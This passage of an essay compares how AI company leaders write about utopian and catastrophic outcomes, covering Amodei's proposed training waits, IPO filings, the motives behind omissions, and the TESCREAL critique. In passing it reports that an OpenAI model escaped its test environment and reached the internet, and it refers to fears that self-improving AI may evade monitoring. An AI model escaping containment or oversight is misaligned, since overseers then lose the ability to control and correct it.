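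*The Adolescence of Technology*, the companion essay on risk, has chapters on misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and unforeseen dangers. In the essay that also attacked Bostrom's paper on timing, Häggström praised Amodei for writing so openly about danger but objected to the way he dismissed the theoretical case for doom. Amodei had written that people who don't build AI systems every day misjudge how often tidy arguments about AI turn out to be wrong. Häggström replied that if laboratory experience shows why those arguments fail, Amodei should give the reasons. That seems right, because an argument from experience is hard for anyone outside the company to check, and Amodei has a large stake in the answer.

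In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for slower development, amid fears that self-improving AI could become difficult to monitor and control and might threaten humanity's existence, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On 30 November he published an essay that Lotz (2026) describes as a second part in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Landymore reports that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

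Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought a voluntary wait of 14 days absurdly short. He had already compared the September proposal to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and he now changed the 50 to 85. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of models would come between the start of self-improvement and dangerous capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei did call the voluntary wait a first small step and an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days each time, which over six generations would add up to about twelve to eighteen months.

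The complaint that company leaders leave out the bad outcome is badly wrong about Amodei. Most of what he has published about danger appears outside *Machines of Loving Grace*, as he says in that essay's first paragraphs.

### Which good outcome the companies promise

The good outcome in these essays is also much more modest than the near-best future that philosophers debate. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He hoped that people a thousand years from now would have jobs that look fake to us but feel important to them. This is close to Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia. By the cosmic standard, it is worth almost nothing unless the space colonies grow enormous, and Altman didn't discuss what they might become.

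Amadori and colleagues sort views of AI into three doctrines. The first is that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. The second is that humanity will lose control of it and probably die out. The third is that AI will replace human workers on a huge scale but leave the basic structure of economies and states in place. The team puts *Machines of Loving Grace* in the third group, along with *Moore's Law for Everything*, a 2021 essay in which Altman proposed taxing companies and land to share out the wealth that AI creates. Two of the four team members work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

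The classification is a little surprising, since both men expect AI far beyond human ability within years. It points to a tension in their essays. An AI that can do a century of science in a decade could presumably also design new weapons and run a government, yet property, elections and national borders all remain in the futures they describe. That makes sense if many parties get powerful AI at about the same time and keep each other in check, but much less sense if the premise of decisive power is true. Amodei's plan for democracies to stay ahead suggests that he takes the premise seriously, at least as a danger.

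By December 2026 Altman himself was criticising the promise of abundance. According to 凤凰网, he said that the industry had implicitly offered people material plenty in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future, and that this sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet. He thought this was the wrong goal as well as bad publicity. MacAskill and Assadi used nearly the same image, people kept like giant pandas, as an example of an existential catastrophe. Altman's remark implies that some versions of "abundance" are bad outcomes, a possibility hardly discussed in the essays of 2024 and 2025.

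### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the main risks of investing in them, so their filings include some of what their manifestos leave out. Six months before Zuckerberg published his letter, Meta warned in its annual report for 2024 that its AI projects might not succeed. It also warned that its AI might produce harmful or false content, discriminate against people or infringe copyright, and that lawsuits and new regulation might follow.

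All of these are dangers to Meta. The rules require companies to disclose what could hurt shareholders, so a company can list many ways a chatbot might lead to a lawsuit but has no reason to discuss what happens to society if the product works perfectly. A permanent concentration of power in one AI company might even be good for its shares. Lawyers also write these lists partly to protect the company from later claims that it hid something, so any item on them is weak evidence of what executives believe.

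Anthropic filed for its own share sale in late October 2026, between Amodei's two calls to slow down, as Parekh noted at the time. According to Fortune, its filings disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments are more informative than a list of risks because they show what the company is betting on. To meet them, Anthropic needs customers to keep paying for better and better AI. It could easily do so with a wait of 14 days but might not with a halt of several years, though someone who had read only Amodei's essays on pacing might expect the company to be preparing for a long pause.

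### Why the bad outcome disappears

The obvious explanation for the omissions is money, since an essay that promises solutions to the remaining problems is more useful for fundraising than one about the end of the world. Altman gave his starkest warnings before he had an AI company. He published his rosiest essay, *The Intelligence Age*, nine days before OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion from investors. He gave no specific reason for the timing, as heise online noted.

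But if this explanation were right, warnings should have faded as the sums grew, and in 2026 they got louder. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay. One morning's trading doesn't prove much, and investors may have decided that 14 days wouldn't cost anything, but the rise makes it hard to argue that talk of danger is always bad for business.

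A warning can even serve a company's interests. Horowitz told Altman that no laboratory can stop on its own and that all of them would have to act together. A limit on every laboratory would protect each leading company from losing to a more reckless rival. That would be both a commercial reason and a good safety reason to support the limit, so we can infer little about a company's motive from its support. Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, guessed that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does.

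Altman may also have changed his mind about the risk. In 2015 he thought the good outcome wasn't the default, in 2024 he expected the remaining problems to be solved, and in 2026 he doubted that humanity could safely let AI improve itself. Events could explain the last change. In the podcast he said that a year earlier he would have insisted that no computer could prove a system unbreakable, but that he was now agnostic about such questions. He said he could no longer predict even 2029 with any confidence. Landymore reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after one of its models escaped its test environment and reached the internet.

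Altman sometimes sounded hopeful and frightened within the same few weeks, so a change of mind can't explain everything. In those cases the audience probably matters more. The newsletter essay *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* reads *The Gentle Singularity* as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable. Altman can be blunter with people who already work for him. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees in October 2026 about three ways the industry might develop superintelligence safely, and in one of them a single company destroys its rivals' chips. But he also voiced many of his fears on popular podcasts, so he wasn't keeping them from the public.

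The most charitable explanation is that different documents serve different purposes. OpenAI's website now has a section called *Intelligence Age*, with essays such as *The future of the firm*, and a separate section for safety. Nobody expects an essay about the future of companies to cover extinction. This separation is fair to readers if the document on risks exists, gets comparable attention, and is easy to find from the optimistic one. Amodei's essays meet these conditions fairly well. OpenAI's website formally meets them, but most people who read that the future will be too bright to describe probably didn't go on to the safety pages. Zuckerberg's letter has no recognised counterpart about catastrophe.

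No single explanation covers all of these authors. Division of labour best explains Amodei's case, because he announced it and then did it. The timing of *The Intelligence Age* makes the commercial explanation hard to dismiss, while audience best explains Altman's shifts within a few weeks. Andreessen considered the bad outcome and didn't believe in it, so his case needs no further explanation.

### Whether both extremes flatter the industry

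The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres would say that adding the catastrophe to these visions doesn't help. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argued that the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse come from the same family of ideologies, which includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, both stories assume that AI companies are building something close to all-powerful. This assumption attracts money and talent and draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and the exploitation of badly paid workers. Companies can then avoid accountability by talking about safety and benefit to humanity.

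Gebru and Torres also made a technical argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for. A system that is supposed to do everything has no specification to test it against, so nobody can show that it is safe. They concluded that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

Altman's own career offers evidence for the flattery charge. He warned of extinction in the spring of 2015, and by December he had helped found a company to build the technology he had warned about. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt, and a story about a model clever enough to escape its confinement does advertise the model. A forecast of a mediocre future, in which AI makes most people slightly better off while a few companies gain a lot of unaccountable power, is much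 less flattering and would not help those companies raise money.

The usual reply is that many people who warn of catastrophe work outside the companies or actively oppose them. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, which would end the leading companies' main project. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, and they counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Amodei had signed the same organisation's warning about extinction in 2023. An organisation trying to make AI companies look impressive to investors would be unlikely to campaign against one just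 before its share sale.

The signers shared a judgement about one company's conduct. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people expect catastrophe.

Gebru and Torres also have an answer to the reply, since their claim is as much about where the ideas came from as about who pays for them. Altman's 2015 posts recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, for comments on a draft. The people who warned about superintelligence helped convince some founders that it was possible and hugely important. But they didn't intend that effect, and it isn't evidence that their warnings were insincere. The warnings could also be true whether or not they were sincere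 or flattering. An oil company might enjoy hearing that its product powers the whole economy, and the claim could still be correct.

Although the two camps disagree, both want researchers to stop trying to build an all-purpose intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can test it properly, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to control it. Either policy would allow AI that reads medical scans or predicts protein shapes, but would rule out the superintelligence on which both Altman's and Zuckerberg's visions depend.
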